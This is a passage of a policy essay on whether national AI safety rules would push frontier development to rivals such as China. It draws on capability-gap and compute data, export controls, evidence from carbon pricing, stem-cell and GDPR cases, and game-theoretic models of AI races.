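Gaps in test scores are much less informative than gaps in months. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that in October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference between the countries' best models at 3%, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark. On the Artificial Analysis index that Tom's Hardware cites, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American model 65, a difference of 28%. The comparisons use different models and dates, but the choice of test also matters a lot. If a test has few questions that only the best models can answer,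 a large difference in ability hardly changes the scores.

Even a lag measured in months shows only how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) calculated that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, with 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index, had matched an American model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, Anthropic's Fable 5 already had 60 points, and the 3.4-month figure doesn't show how long a Chinese developer would need to reach that score.

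### Why ten times the compute can mean a lead of only months

Alexander's figure of a tenfold advantage in compute implies a lead of one to two years, but most tests find a lead of four to eight months. Suppose the leader has *R* times as much training compute as the follower, both know the same methods, and each year's bigger training runs and better methods together improve models as much as a *k*-fold increase in compute would. The follower is then log *R*/log *k* years behind. With *R* = 10, the lag is one year if *k* is 10 and two years if *k* is about 3.2, which matches Alexander's range. For a lag of seven months, *k* would have to be about 50, and for four months, 1,000. Progress that fast is hard to believe, so something else must be helping the follower.

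One reason is that *R* in this formula is the ratio for the best models, while Alexander's figure of ten is a ratio of national totals. American chips also serve customers and run experiments, and several competing companies share them. A country with fewer chips can put a larger share of them into a single model.

Compute also predicts ability less closely than the formula implies. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, scored 147 after training with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 86 times as many as Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for both American models speculative, and the margins of error on all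 three scores overlap.

Copying also shortens the lag. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which gives it some of the benefit of the other company's compute without paying for it. Counting only the compute used to train a distilled model therefore understates what it took to produce its abilities. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, The Korea Times reports.

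The lag in months is the better guide to how long a country can delay before a rival catches up. The compute ratio is more useful for judging leakage, because a rival needs chips to take over displaced training.

### What limits a rival's ability to take up the work

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's constraint is its supply of advanced chips and memory. The United States sharply restricted chip exports in 2023. Alexander writes that Chinese developers have since relied mainly on American chips, either stockpiled beforehand or smuggled in through countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

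Alexander cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would be 10, and if the United States also allowed direct sales of advanced chips, it would fall to about 2. In one scenario with aggressive exports, China would add more than the United States. If the ratio of total compute fell from 10 to 2, the United States would lose 8 to 17 months of its lead on Alexander's scale, compared with three to six days from the safety rules. He therefore finds it inconsistent to oppose safety rules because of China while supporting chip sales to China.

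Washington has approved limited exports to China of the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing then discouraged Chinese developers from buying it, even though it outperforms the domestic chips available to them, to steer demand to Chinese manufacturers. A projection that assumes China buys every chip it is allowed to buy could therefore overstate how far the ratio would fall.

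Chinese developers have also rented American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The Commerce Department recently tightened the rules on these rentals, and according to Tom's Hardware, the region now has more computing capacity than it can use. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases because it can't get enough chips. If that is right, a Chinese company would need to find more chips before it could take over the work of an American company that had stopped training.

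Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls have backfired. The gap in ability had narrowed after three years of tightening, and they argue that the controls forced China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. But a narrowing gap can't show what would have happened without the controls. Alexander points out that Chinese researchers already had every reason to use chips efficiently. Krishnan notes that Liang Wenfeng, who runs China's DeepSeek, has said access to chips is his biggest barrier.

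The shortage won't last forever. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and Alexander expects China to compete seriously on compute by about 2035 and probably to pull ahead after that. A rule that causes little leakage today could cause more in ten years.

Export controls also affect how much leakage a domestic rule causes. If American developers trained less, they would buy fewer chips, and Nvidia would look for other customers. Under strict controls, those customers would mostly be in allied countries or other industries, but under loose controls some would be Chinese developers, and the training could move to China with the chips. Anthropic argues that democracies should protect their lead in compute by not making it easier for the Chinese government to catch up.

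China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian doesn't think this matters much while chips are scarce, since training a model requires both. Cheap electricity does make it easier to run less efficient chips.

Researchers aren't moving to China in large numbers either. Qian reports that of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much and give researchers less compute for experiments. A long halt in the United States would weaken the American advantage, because researchers who stay for the chance to work on the best models might leave if nobody could train those models.

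Copying needs fewer chips than original work, but it only gives a rival what the leader has already built. If American developers paused, Chinese developers could copy the American work they still lacked, but would then have to make further progress themselves. Krishnan doubts that theft currently drives Chinese progress.

### Comparing the delay with the lead

When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, as Qian recounts. If the lead is *G* months, a rule delays home developers by *d* months, and the rival advances at a fraction *v* of the normal frontier pace during the delay, the remaining lead is

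*G* − *vd*

The table assumes the rival keeps up the full pace, so *v* = 1. It uses leads of four and seven months, which cover most of the test results, and nine months for the latest forecast. A negative number means the rival is ahead.

| Rule | Delay | If the lead is 4 months | If it is 7 | If it is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Under a week | Almost 4 | Almost 7 | Almost 9 |
| 30-day review before release | 1 month | 3 | 6 | 8 |
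| Three-month test before release | 3 months | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| One-year halt | 12 months | −8 | −5 | −3 |

A reporting duty barely delays a developer, because work can continue while staff write the report. A week is a generous estimate of the delay, even if Alexander's full 2% applies. The 30-day review resembles the voluntary cyber review that the US government set up by executive order in June 2026, and it also leaves most of the lead in place.

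How much the three-month test slows a developer depends on what the developer may do while it waits. If it can train its next model, every release comes out three months later, but the delay doesn't accumulate. The company can also use the finished model internally, so its research may hardly slow down. But if the law bars it from starting the next model until the last one has passed, it loses three months with each model. A company that would otherwise produce two models a year would lose up to six months a year, and at that rate a seven-month lead would be gone in little more than a year.

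Testing a model before release in the United States may also delay some of the work of Chinese developers, who can't copy a model through distillation until it is available to the public. China's review before release takes time too, so the US lead shrinks only by the difference between the two countries' delays.

A one-year halt uses up every lead in the table if China continues at full pace. China would have to advance at less than a third of the normal pace for a four-month lead to survive, or at less than 58% for a seven-month lead. A shortage of chips and the lack of new American models to copy might slow it that much, but a government would take a large risk by relying on this. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". Even if Alexander's figure of one to two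 years is right, a one-year halt would use up at least half of the lead.

These differences affect whether a rule meets the earlier condition for being worth having, *aK* > *qV*, where *q* is the added chance of losing the lead. For a reporting duty, *q* is close to zero, so the duty meets the condition even if it prevents very little harm and losing the lead would be terrible. For a three-month test, *q* depends on whether the lead is nearer four months or nine. For a halt by one country alone, *q* is large, so the halt is worth it only if it makes a catastrophe much less likely.

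Some American policymakers would want a longer lead before accepting even the milder rules. On a trip to Washington, several people told Qian that the United States should first get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. If no lead would be long enough for them, measuring it more accurately won't change their minds about a three-month test.

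## What happened when one jurisdiction regulated alone

Chip supplies and test scores indicate roughly how much AI work a rival could take over, but not how much companies actually move when one government tightens its rules. Other industries have often faced rules that only one government imposed. The best evidence comes from climate policy, where a rule in one place also protects everyone else and manufacturers have long warned that they would have to leave.

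### What models of carbon pricing predict

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, caps the total emissions of Europe's power stations and heavy industry. Companies need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit and can trade permits with one another, so emitting has a price. A steelmaker in a country without such a system doesn't pay that price. If it takes sales from a European competitor, some of the emissions cut in Europe move abroad.

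Economists first estimated the leakage rate with computer models of trade. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) collected 310 estimates from 25 studies. For policies without border measures, the mean was 14%, and most estimates lay between 5% and 25%. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed a different set of 25 modelling studies and found a mean of 27%, with results from −8% to 90%. A negative rate means emissions abroad fell too, for example because cleaner technology spread. Models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than those from other models, which often cover only electricity or a few polluting industries.

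The predicted leakage falls as more countries take part. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, covering another 10% of world emissions lowers the leakage rate by almost 5 percentage points. Leakage also depends on which countries stay out. In one model they cite, leakage through lost competitiveness drops from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort.

Some models also include an indirect route, in which Europe burns less coal and gas, world fuel prices fall, and other countries burn more. Similarly, if one country's AI developers bought fewer chips, chip prices could fall and developers elsewhere could buy more.

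### What companies did

*Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) looked for leakage inside companies that already operated in several regions and should therefore find it easiest to shift production. The study used emissions reports by region from 1,122 companies for 2007 to 2014, and 261 of these companies owned plants in the EU's emissions trading system. If the system caused leakage, Europe's share of emissions should have fallen faster in those 261 companies than in the rest. It didn't, even in the industries that the European Commission considered most at risk. The highest leakage rate consistent with the data was between 6% and 14%, depending on the sample.

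Those limits depend on measuring shares, which cancel out booms and slumps that affect a whole company. The same study's figures in tonnes are much less precise. Each year the regulated companies' European emissions fell by 0.515 million tonnes relative to the others, while their emissions elsewhere rose by 0.107 million. Taken at face value, that is a leakage rate of 21%. But the second figure has a standard error of about 0.19, so emissions abroad could have fallen, or risen by almost half a million tonnes. The study also doesn't capture sales lost to foreign competitors, because it covers emissions only within each company.

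Trade data can show those lost sales. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, examined the value of traded goods and the carbon emitted in making them, and found no evidence of leakage. Two OECD working papers did find some. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk* gives a rough estimate that leakage through trade offset about 13% of domestic emissions cuts in cement and steel. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. Its median leakage rate is about 3%, but the average is 14% because small open economies and industries such as basic metals have much higher rates.

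Emissions and trade may take years to respond, so other researchers looked at investment. Koch and Basse Mama (2019), in *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?*, compared regulated German multinationals with similar unregulated ones. The average effect on investment outside the EU was −0.2%, with a large standard error. But a small group of companies with little heavy equipment increased their foreign investment by 52%, give or take 47 points. These companies weren't in energy-intensive industries and emitted little, so their moves could shift few emissions abroad. Koch told Clean Energy Wire that the effect was particularly small in energy-intensive industries, where moving is expensive.

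The Bundesbank's *What impact does European climate policy have on German foreign direct investment?* (2024) found no significant difference between high-emitting and low-emitting companies in how their investment changed around the stricter emissions trading rules of 2013 and 2021. The share of German manufacturers' foreign equity capital held outside the European Economic Area, the area the EU's emissions trading system covers, did rise from 52% in 2005 to 68% in 2022, but that rise alone doesn't show that the system caused it. High emitters already had more capital outside the area before the 2013 reform. The bank suggests that they had always preferred countries with cheap energy, or that some had moved early because they expected the system.

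*The pollution haven effect and investment leakage* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion, reporting that pressure from the system led polluting multinationals to invest in countries with laxer rules between 2013 and 2020. When Chen and colleagues pooled the more reliable studies of trading systems in several countries, they also found the clearest signs of movement in investment.

| What might move | Evidence | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
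|---|---|---|---|
| Trade in goods | 13 estimates from 3 studies | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Emissions within a company | 4 studies | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Electricity between US states | 60 estimates from 4 studies | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Investment | 25 estimates from 4 studies | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

The studies measured different things, and these effects aren't leakage rates, so readers can't rank the routes by effect size. Only the interval for investment excludes zero. Some of the investment studies count new foreign subsidiaries, which companies may set up to prepare for a move they never make.

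The electricity row has a wide interval, but leakage should be easiest for a product like electricity, because power from an unregulated state is identical to power from a regulated one and the lines between them already exist. In one model that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage from California's trading system is 45%.

### Why models and measurements differ

The two methods measure different things. Models usually compare the world with and without a policy, so they can include changes in world fuel prices and in unregulated companies' sales. Studies after the fact mostly compare regulated companies with unregulated ones. If a policy lowers the world price of coal and both groups burn more of it, the comparison misses the increase. But models often assume that capital can't cross borders, so they leave out the investment that studies after the fact have detected.

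Europe also protected its industries with free permits during the years economists studied. Suppose a plant emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, and a permit to emit one tonne costs €25. Without free permits, the plant pays €50 per tonne of steel. If the government gives it permits for 1.8 tonnes, it buys only 0.2 and pays €5. It still gains €25 from each tonne of emissions it avoids, because it can sell the permit it no longer needs. If the free permits stop when the plant closes, a plant that leaves Europe loses permits worth €45 per tonne of steel.

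Permits were also cheap for much of the period. The price fell from €24 to €4 between 2008 and 2013. It passed €50 in May 2021 and €80 by the end of that year, but the Bundesbank's data end in 2022, so companies had little time to respond to the higher prices by building plants elsewhere before the data ended. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, says in its *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026) that low prices and protective measures can explain why researchers have found so little leakage.

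That explanation is probably right for Europe, but a low price doesn't always prevent leakage. Prices in China's regional trading schemes averaged only about $5 a tonne, yet researchers found regulated companies shifting emissions to unregulated sister companies. In Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, by contrast, companies cut emissions at their unregulated sites as well as their regulated ones.

For AI, the carbon results are most useful as evidence about mild rules. Alexander estimates that testing and paperwork would amount to 1% to 2% of training costs. That is a smaller burden than the unprotected steel plant's €50 a tonne, which would be about 8% of the price if steel sold for, say, €600 a tonne. Large companies rarely left Europe over costs like these. The carbon data include nothing comparable to a ban on large training runs, since no permit price came close to stopping a whole industry.

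### Polluting industries that did move

In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air, and many of the plants affected were recycling car batteries. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) found that airborne lead then dropped sharply near these plants, while exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly. Mexican recyclers increased production relative to comparable industries. Birth outcomes worsened within two miles of their plants compared with areas slightly farther away, and the NBER's *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico* (2021) describes more babies with low birth weight.

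This is strong evidence because several measurements are consistent: the batteries crossed the border, output rose, and the harm appeared close to the plants. The industry was also easy to move because Mexico already had recycling plants, so American companies could export the batteries without building anything. Regulators who think only about expensive factories could easily miss this kind of leakage.

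The US Clean Air Act gives a longer record. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, compared American multinationals that the law's amendments regulated more or less strictly, using data from 1966 to 1999. Regulation led them to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. These figures don't give a leakage rate, because they don't include the fall in output at home.

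Heavily regulated companies didn't favour developing countries for their new investment. Companies that leave a strict country may care more about skilled workers, customers or reliable courts than about the laxest rules. That makes it more plausible that AI developers leaving the United States would go somewhere other than China.

### Stem cells and dangerous pathogens

Research depends on people and ideas, so factories are a poor guide to it. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. Research on newer lines remained legal with private or state money, but laboratories had to keep it separate from federally funded work.

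American research on human embryonic stem cells fell behind for a while. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated that American scientists' output building on the key discoveries fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the loss came between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, led by researchers at elite universities and those with foreign partners. *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006) reported that the American share of papers in the field fell from about a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004.

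The US share could have fallen even if no research had moved abroad. Britain had adopted permissive rules in early 2001 and Singapore was spending heavily on biomedical research, so both would probably have published more whatever Bush decided. Some scientists did leave, including Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell researcher who moved from San Francisco to Cambridge in 2001. But much of the replacement money came from inside the United States. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research, which let scientists avoid the federal limit without leaving the country.

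In October 2014, the US government tried a second time to hold back research by pausing funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause stopped 21 projects, though officials later exempted 10 of them. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a system for reviewing such proposals.

No one seems to have carefully estimated how much of this research moved abroad, and doing so would be hard with so few projects. The pause also affected work outside the United States. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam relied on American money for some of its influenza experiments, and those had to wait for American approval just as experiments in Wisconsin did. A country that pays for much of the research in a field can therefore slow that research in other countries.

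The American grant at the centre of the dispute over coronavirus research in Wuhan began in June 2014, before the US pause on funding gain-of-function research. Critics sometimes argue that the pause pushed the research to Wuhan, but the dispute is largely about whether the pause should have covered the work. It therefore concerns enforcement and isn't an example of research moving because of a rule.

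### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applies to companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU. A company that moves to California must still comply unless it gives up its European users.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared deals in young European technology companies with deals in American ones before and after GDPR took effect. The weekly number of European deals fell by about 18% relative to the American number. Investors may have stopped funding some companies, or they may have funded American companies instead. If they moved their money, the comparison exaggerates the European loss, because each deal that moves lowers the European count by one and raises the American count by one.

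Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, about a third of the apps disappeared and the rate of new arrivals fell by half. The study relies heavily on timing to link these changes to the law, because there was no similar store that the law didn't affect. Still, the drop was large, and it is a warning that a rule can reduce the number of products available even if no developer relocates. Abandoned apps aren't leakage, because nobody is making them abroad instead.

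GDPR, like current AI law, applies wherever a product's users are, but it also burdened very small developers. The American catastrophe rules put their main duties on large companies. They are therefore unlikely to drive out small companies on the scale seen in the app store after GDPR, unless legislators lower the thresholds or training costs fall so far that small companies cross them.

### AI products withheld from Europe

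Several AI products reached Europeans late or in a reduced form. Google left the EU out when it extended its chatbot Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023, and launched it there in July after discussions with Ireland's privacy regulator. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back new AI features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached European iPhones the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it wouldn't release its next models that handle images as well as text in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

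The disputes behind these decisions were mostly about personal data and competition, so they provide little evidence of what a duty to test for catastrophic risks would do. Delaying a release in Europe also did not require any change in training. Google had already built Bard's model, and Apple continued to develop its features in the United States. Europeans went without access for some months, but frontier development did not fall in Europe or rise elsewhere as a result, so there was no leakage.

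A delay could affect development indirectly. A company that earns less in Europe has less money for its next training run, wherever it trains. European programmers and scientists who lack the latest tools may find it harder to build competing models. Both effects would reduce development, although the second could leave Europe more dependent on foreign developers.

In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned about four weeks later, at the end of April, after the company added privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. Italy thus obtained changes from a company in San Francisco, and OpenAI didn't move any development in response.

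The ban did disrupt users' work. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used data from GitHub, a site where people store and share code, to compare more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Search and traffic data suggested that many people had turned to tools that hide a user's location. People who wanted to use the model could therefore get around the ban easily, but hiding their location wouldn't have enabled them to train a similar one.

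### Threats to leave and actual departures

Companies predict relocation more often than they relocate. In a survey of about 800 European manufacturers cited by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, companies in the trading system were more likely than others to say they might shrink their European operations in response to future carbon prices. But *Little to no evidence for alleged industrial exodus due to climate policy*, a statement from the Potsdam climate institute (PIK) about Koch and Basse Mama's study, says the many relocations companies had predicted in surveys hadn't appeared in official investment data. Koch warned that this could change.

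AI companies have behaved similarly so far. OpenAI warned in 2023 that it might leave the EU, but within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had no plans to go. The company later opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign but continued to operate in Europe.

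In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill, SB 1047, arguing that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody can check the prediction. California adopted the milder SB 53 a year later, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

Moves by Elon Musk's companies could easily be mistaken for responses to California's AI rules. In July 2024 Musk announced that SpaceX, which has since absorbed his AI company xAI, would move its headquarters from California to Texas. He blamed a state law about schools and pupils' gender identity. This was more than a year before SB 53, and in August 2024 he publicly supported SB 1047. xAI chose Memphis, Tennessee, for its main training centre in 2024, also before SB 53. Companies often put large training centres far from headquarters just because the centres need so much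 electricity and land.

No well-documented case has emerged of a frontier developer moving its headquarters or training because of the AI Act or California's law. This is only weak evidence that the rules don't push development abroad. The main American developers did little of their largest-scale training in the EU, so they had little to move. If Europe's rules discouraged someone from starting a company in Paris, nobody would record that as a departure. New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until January 2027, and any relocation in response to them may take years to show up.

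Under these laws, a company would gain little by moving its computers to another state or country, because it would usually keep the same duties as long as it wanted the same customers.

### How closely these cases resemble frontier AI

The table compares the cases on features that affect whether a rule moves an activity elsewhere. The cost entries are rough judgements. The last two rows separate the laws now in force from a halt that one country imposes on its own territory.

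| Case | How easily the activity moves | How concentrated its inputs are | Cost of complying | What the rule follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European heavy industry | Slowly, because plants are expensive | Low | Low with free permits | Place of production |
| US battery recycling | Easily, by exporting used batteries | Low | Probably high for affected plants | Place of production |
| US stem-cell research | Ideas move quickly, laboratories slowly | Moderate | Loss of federal money | Federal funding |
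| US pathogen research | Slowly | High, with few secure laboratories | Loss of federal money | Federal funding |
| EU data protection | Easily for software | Low | High for small companies | Product |
| Frontier AI under current laws | Quickly if chips are free elsewhere | Very high | Perhaps 1% to 2% of training costs | Mostly the product |
| Frontier AI under a national halt | Quickly if chips are free elsewhere | Very high | Loss of all new models | Place of production |

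Under current laws, frontier AI shares the features that kept leakage low in Europe, since complying costs little and moving abroad brings little benefit. Under a national halt, it would be more like battery recycling. A developer would have a strong reason to move its work abroad, and could do so by renting computers there and sending its code, much as American companies sent their batteries to existing plants abroad.

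Unlike recyclers in Mexico, foreign data centres can't expand quickly while chips are scarce. Export controls could also stop an American company from moving its own chips to some countries. But Gulf states with cheap energy are already building very large data centres.

Koch and Basse Mama's result about mobile companies may not apply to AI either. The German companies most able to move emitted little, so their departure hardly affected the climate. An AI company that rents all its computing power might be both easy to relocate and close to building the most dangerous model.

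The small number of frontier developers is another reason for caution. An average over 1,122 companies changes very little if one of them leaves. Suppose a country has five developers, each doing 20 units of work, and a rule leads one of them to move all its training abroad while the others carry on as before. Development falls by 20 units at home and rises by 20 abroad, so the leakage rate is 100%, although four of the five companies stayed. A study done before that company left might have found no leakage.

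### A rival government that wants the technology

The companies and researchers in these cases mostly followed profits or funding. European steelmakers compared the price of permits with the cost of a new plant, and battery dealers compared the prices recyclers would pay. Even when governments competed for the work, as Britain and Singapore did for stem-cell scientists, they wanted discoveries and new industries and didn't expect a lead in the field to decide a war.

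A government that treats frontier AI as a matter of national security may pay for a training run that would lose money. It may also divert scarce chips from commercial users or hide the work in a military laboratory. Estimates based on prices, such as the 14% average for trade in manufactured goods, can't capture these decisions. Much of the data would also be missing, because researchers can't count secret training runs the way they could count lorries of batteries at the Mexican border.

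A rival government might already be training AI as fast as its chips allow, in which case a rule abroad would cause no extra development there. The rival might also slow down if it had been racing mainly out of fear of the country that has now held back. The studies of carbon, batteries and stem cells therefore can't establish whether a rival government would speed up or slow down, or by how much.

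## How a rival state responds to another's restraint

When one country restrains its AI developers, a rival can try to get ahead, or it can show restraint too because it has less reason to hurry. No past case shows which of these a government would choose with frontier AI. Economists and AI researchers have instead built models in which each side chooses its best action given what it expects the other to do.

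### Hoel's model of pollution cuts

*Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) studied a country that cuts its pollution further than its own interest requires. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) restates the model, in which two countries' cuts are added together (the summation rule).

As in the earlier summation example, country 2 does less when country 1 does more. For each extra unit that country 1 cuts, country 2 takes back

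*b*/(*b* + *k*)

where *b* is how fast the marginal benefit falls and *k* is how fast country 2's marginal cost rises. In that example, *b* was 1 and *k* was 2, which gives an offset of a third. If country 2's costs rose more slowly, with *k* at 0.25, it would cancel 80%. The offset never reaches 100%, so total pollution still falls. But Hoel also found that total pollution can rise, which may happen if the countries negotiate afterwards and the one that has already acted has less left to bargain with.

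AI accidents don't have to follow this pattern. If the two countries' risks are independent and the United States cuts its own from 5% to 1%, each percentage point that China removes from its risk lowers the world's by 0.99 points instead of 0.95, so China has slightly more reason to be careful. The bigger worry is that China would race, which Hoel's model leaves out because neither country in it gains by finishing first.

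Brandt describes a case in which others follow the country that goes first. Suppose nobody knows what cutting pollution costs, but the cost is similar everywhere, and one country finds out that it is low. The others have reason to doubt its word, because every country wants the others to do more. But if it makes a large cut that would be foolish if cuts were expensive, the others can infer that the cost is low and have a reason to cut as well. Similarly, an American testing law that barely slowed American developers would be evidence for Beijing that such a law would barely slow Chinese ones. This works less well if the effects differ between countries, for example because Chinese developers have fewer chips to spare for tests. Brandt also warns that the country most likely to go first is the one most optimistic about being followed, so it will probably be disappointed.

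### One payoff table, two games

Suppose two countries each choose between restraint and racing. The risk of an AI catastrophe is zero if both hold back, 12% if one races and 16% if both do. The second country to race adds less risk because both may run into the same failure. Each country loses 100 if a catastrophe happens. A country that races alone gains *g* from its lead, and the other loses *g*.

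| Home country | Rival | Home's payoff if *g* = 15 | Home's payoff if *g* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Restrains | 3 | −4 |
| Restrains | Races | −27 | −20 |
| Races | Races | −16 | −16 |

When *g* is 15, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing yields 3 rather than 0 if the rival holds back, and −16 rather than −27 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get −16 although both would get 0 if they held back. If one country restrains itself by law, the other still races and gets 3.

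With *g* at 8, a country still races if its rival does, but prefers restraint if the rival restrains, because a payoff of 0 is better than −4. Game theorists call this an assurance game. In this game, a country that visibly commits to restraint gives its rival a good reason to follow. If neither can see what the other is doing, restraint is the better choice only for a country that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back. At *g* = 11, it would need to be more than 87.5% sure.

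With these risks, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *g* is above 12 and an assurance game when *g* is between 4 and 12. When *g* is below 4, restraint is best even if the rival races. The thresholds depend on the risk, so a government that thinks the risks are a tenth as high faces a prisoner's dilemma when *g* is above 1.2. Two governments that agree about the value of leading can therefore face different games if they disagree about the danger.

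### Racing to the Precipice

Racing is all or nothing in the table, but developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The enmity *e* runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

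Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to lower its own safety to *s* − Δ. It then succeeds with probability *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

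| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Disaster risk if *e* = 1 | Disaster risk if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

A larger lead makes the outcome safer, and so does less enmity. Anything that only slows the leader makes the outcome more dangerous.

The model does not include laws, but its assumptions imply how a law binding only the leader would change the risk. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, for example, the risk is 80% without a law. Under a weak law that requires a safety level of 0.3, the rival overtakes with a level of about 0.1, and the risk rises to 90%. Under a stronger law that requires 0.6, the rival still overtakes but needs to go no lower than about 0.4, so the risk falls to 60%. The leader loses the race in both cases, so a government that considers second place as bad as a disaster would pass neither law.

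This result depends heavily on the assumption that safety always slows a developer down. If tests add only 1% or 2% to the cost of training, as Alexander estimates, a developer can become much safer while keeping almost all of its lead.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams and more information can increase the danger. With maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If everyone's capability is public, the risks rise to 67% and 83%, because teams that find they are close in capability cut safety to stay ahead.

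### Cooperation between developers

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, look at companies instead of states in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In the paper, each company chooses how much to invest in safety, security and the study of social effects, and each values first place more than second and second more than third. When one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its competitors expect to drop in the ranking and have a reason to make cuts too. They may all end up in about the same order as before, with more dangerous products.

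Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Four of them correspond to entries in the payoff table:

- a large shared gain when everyone cooperates, the 0 in the first row
- little to gain from exploiting others' restraint, the 3 or −4
- limited losses for a company that cooperates alone, the −27 or −20
- a large shared loss when nobody cooperates, the −16

The fifth is trust, which corresponds to the probability that the rival will hold back.

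The United States and China have little trust in each other, and both would lose a great deal in an AI catastrophe. A country can limit the risk of acting alone by choosing a mild rule. If it is seven months ahead, a one-month review risks much less than a year-long halt to training, so it can adopt the review and see whether its rival responds.

Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make it expensive to sell unsafe products. A national AI law could do the same for competitors within one country, but not for two rival governments.

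### When a larger lead is more dangerous

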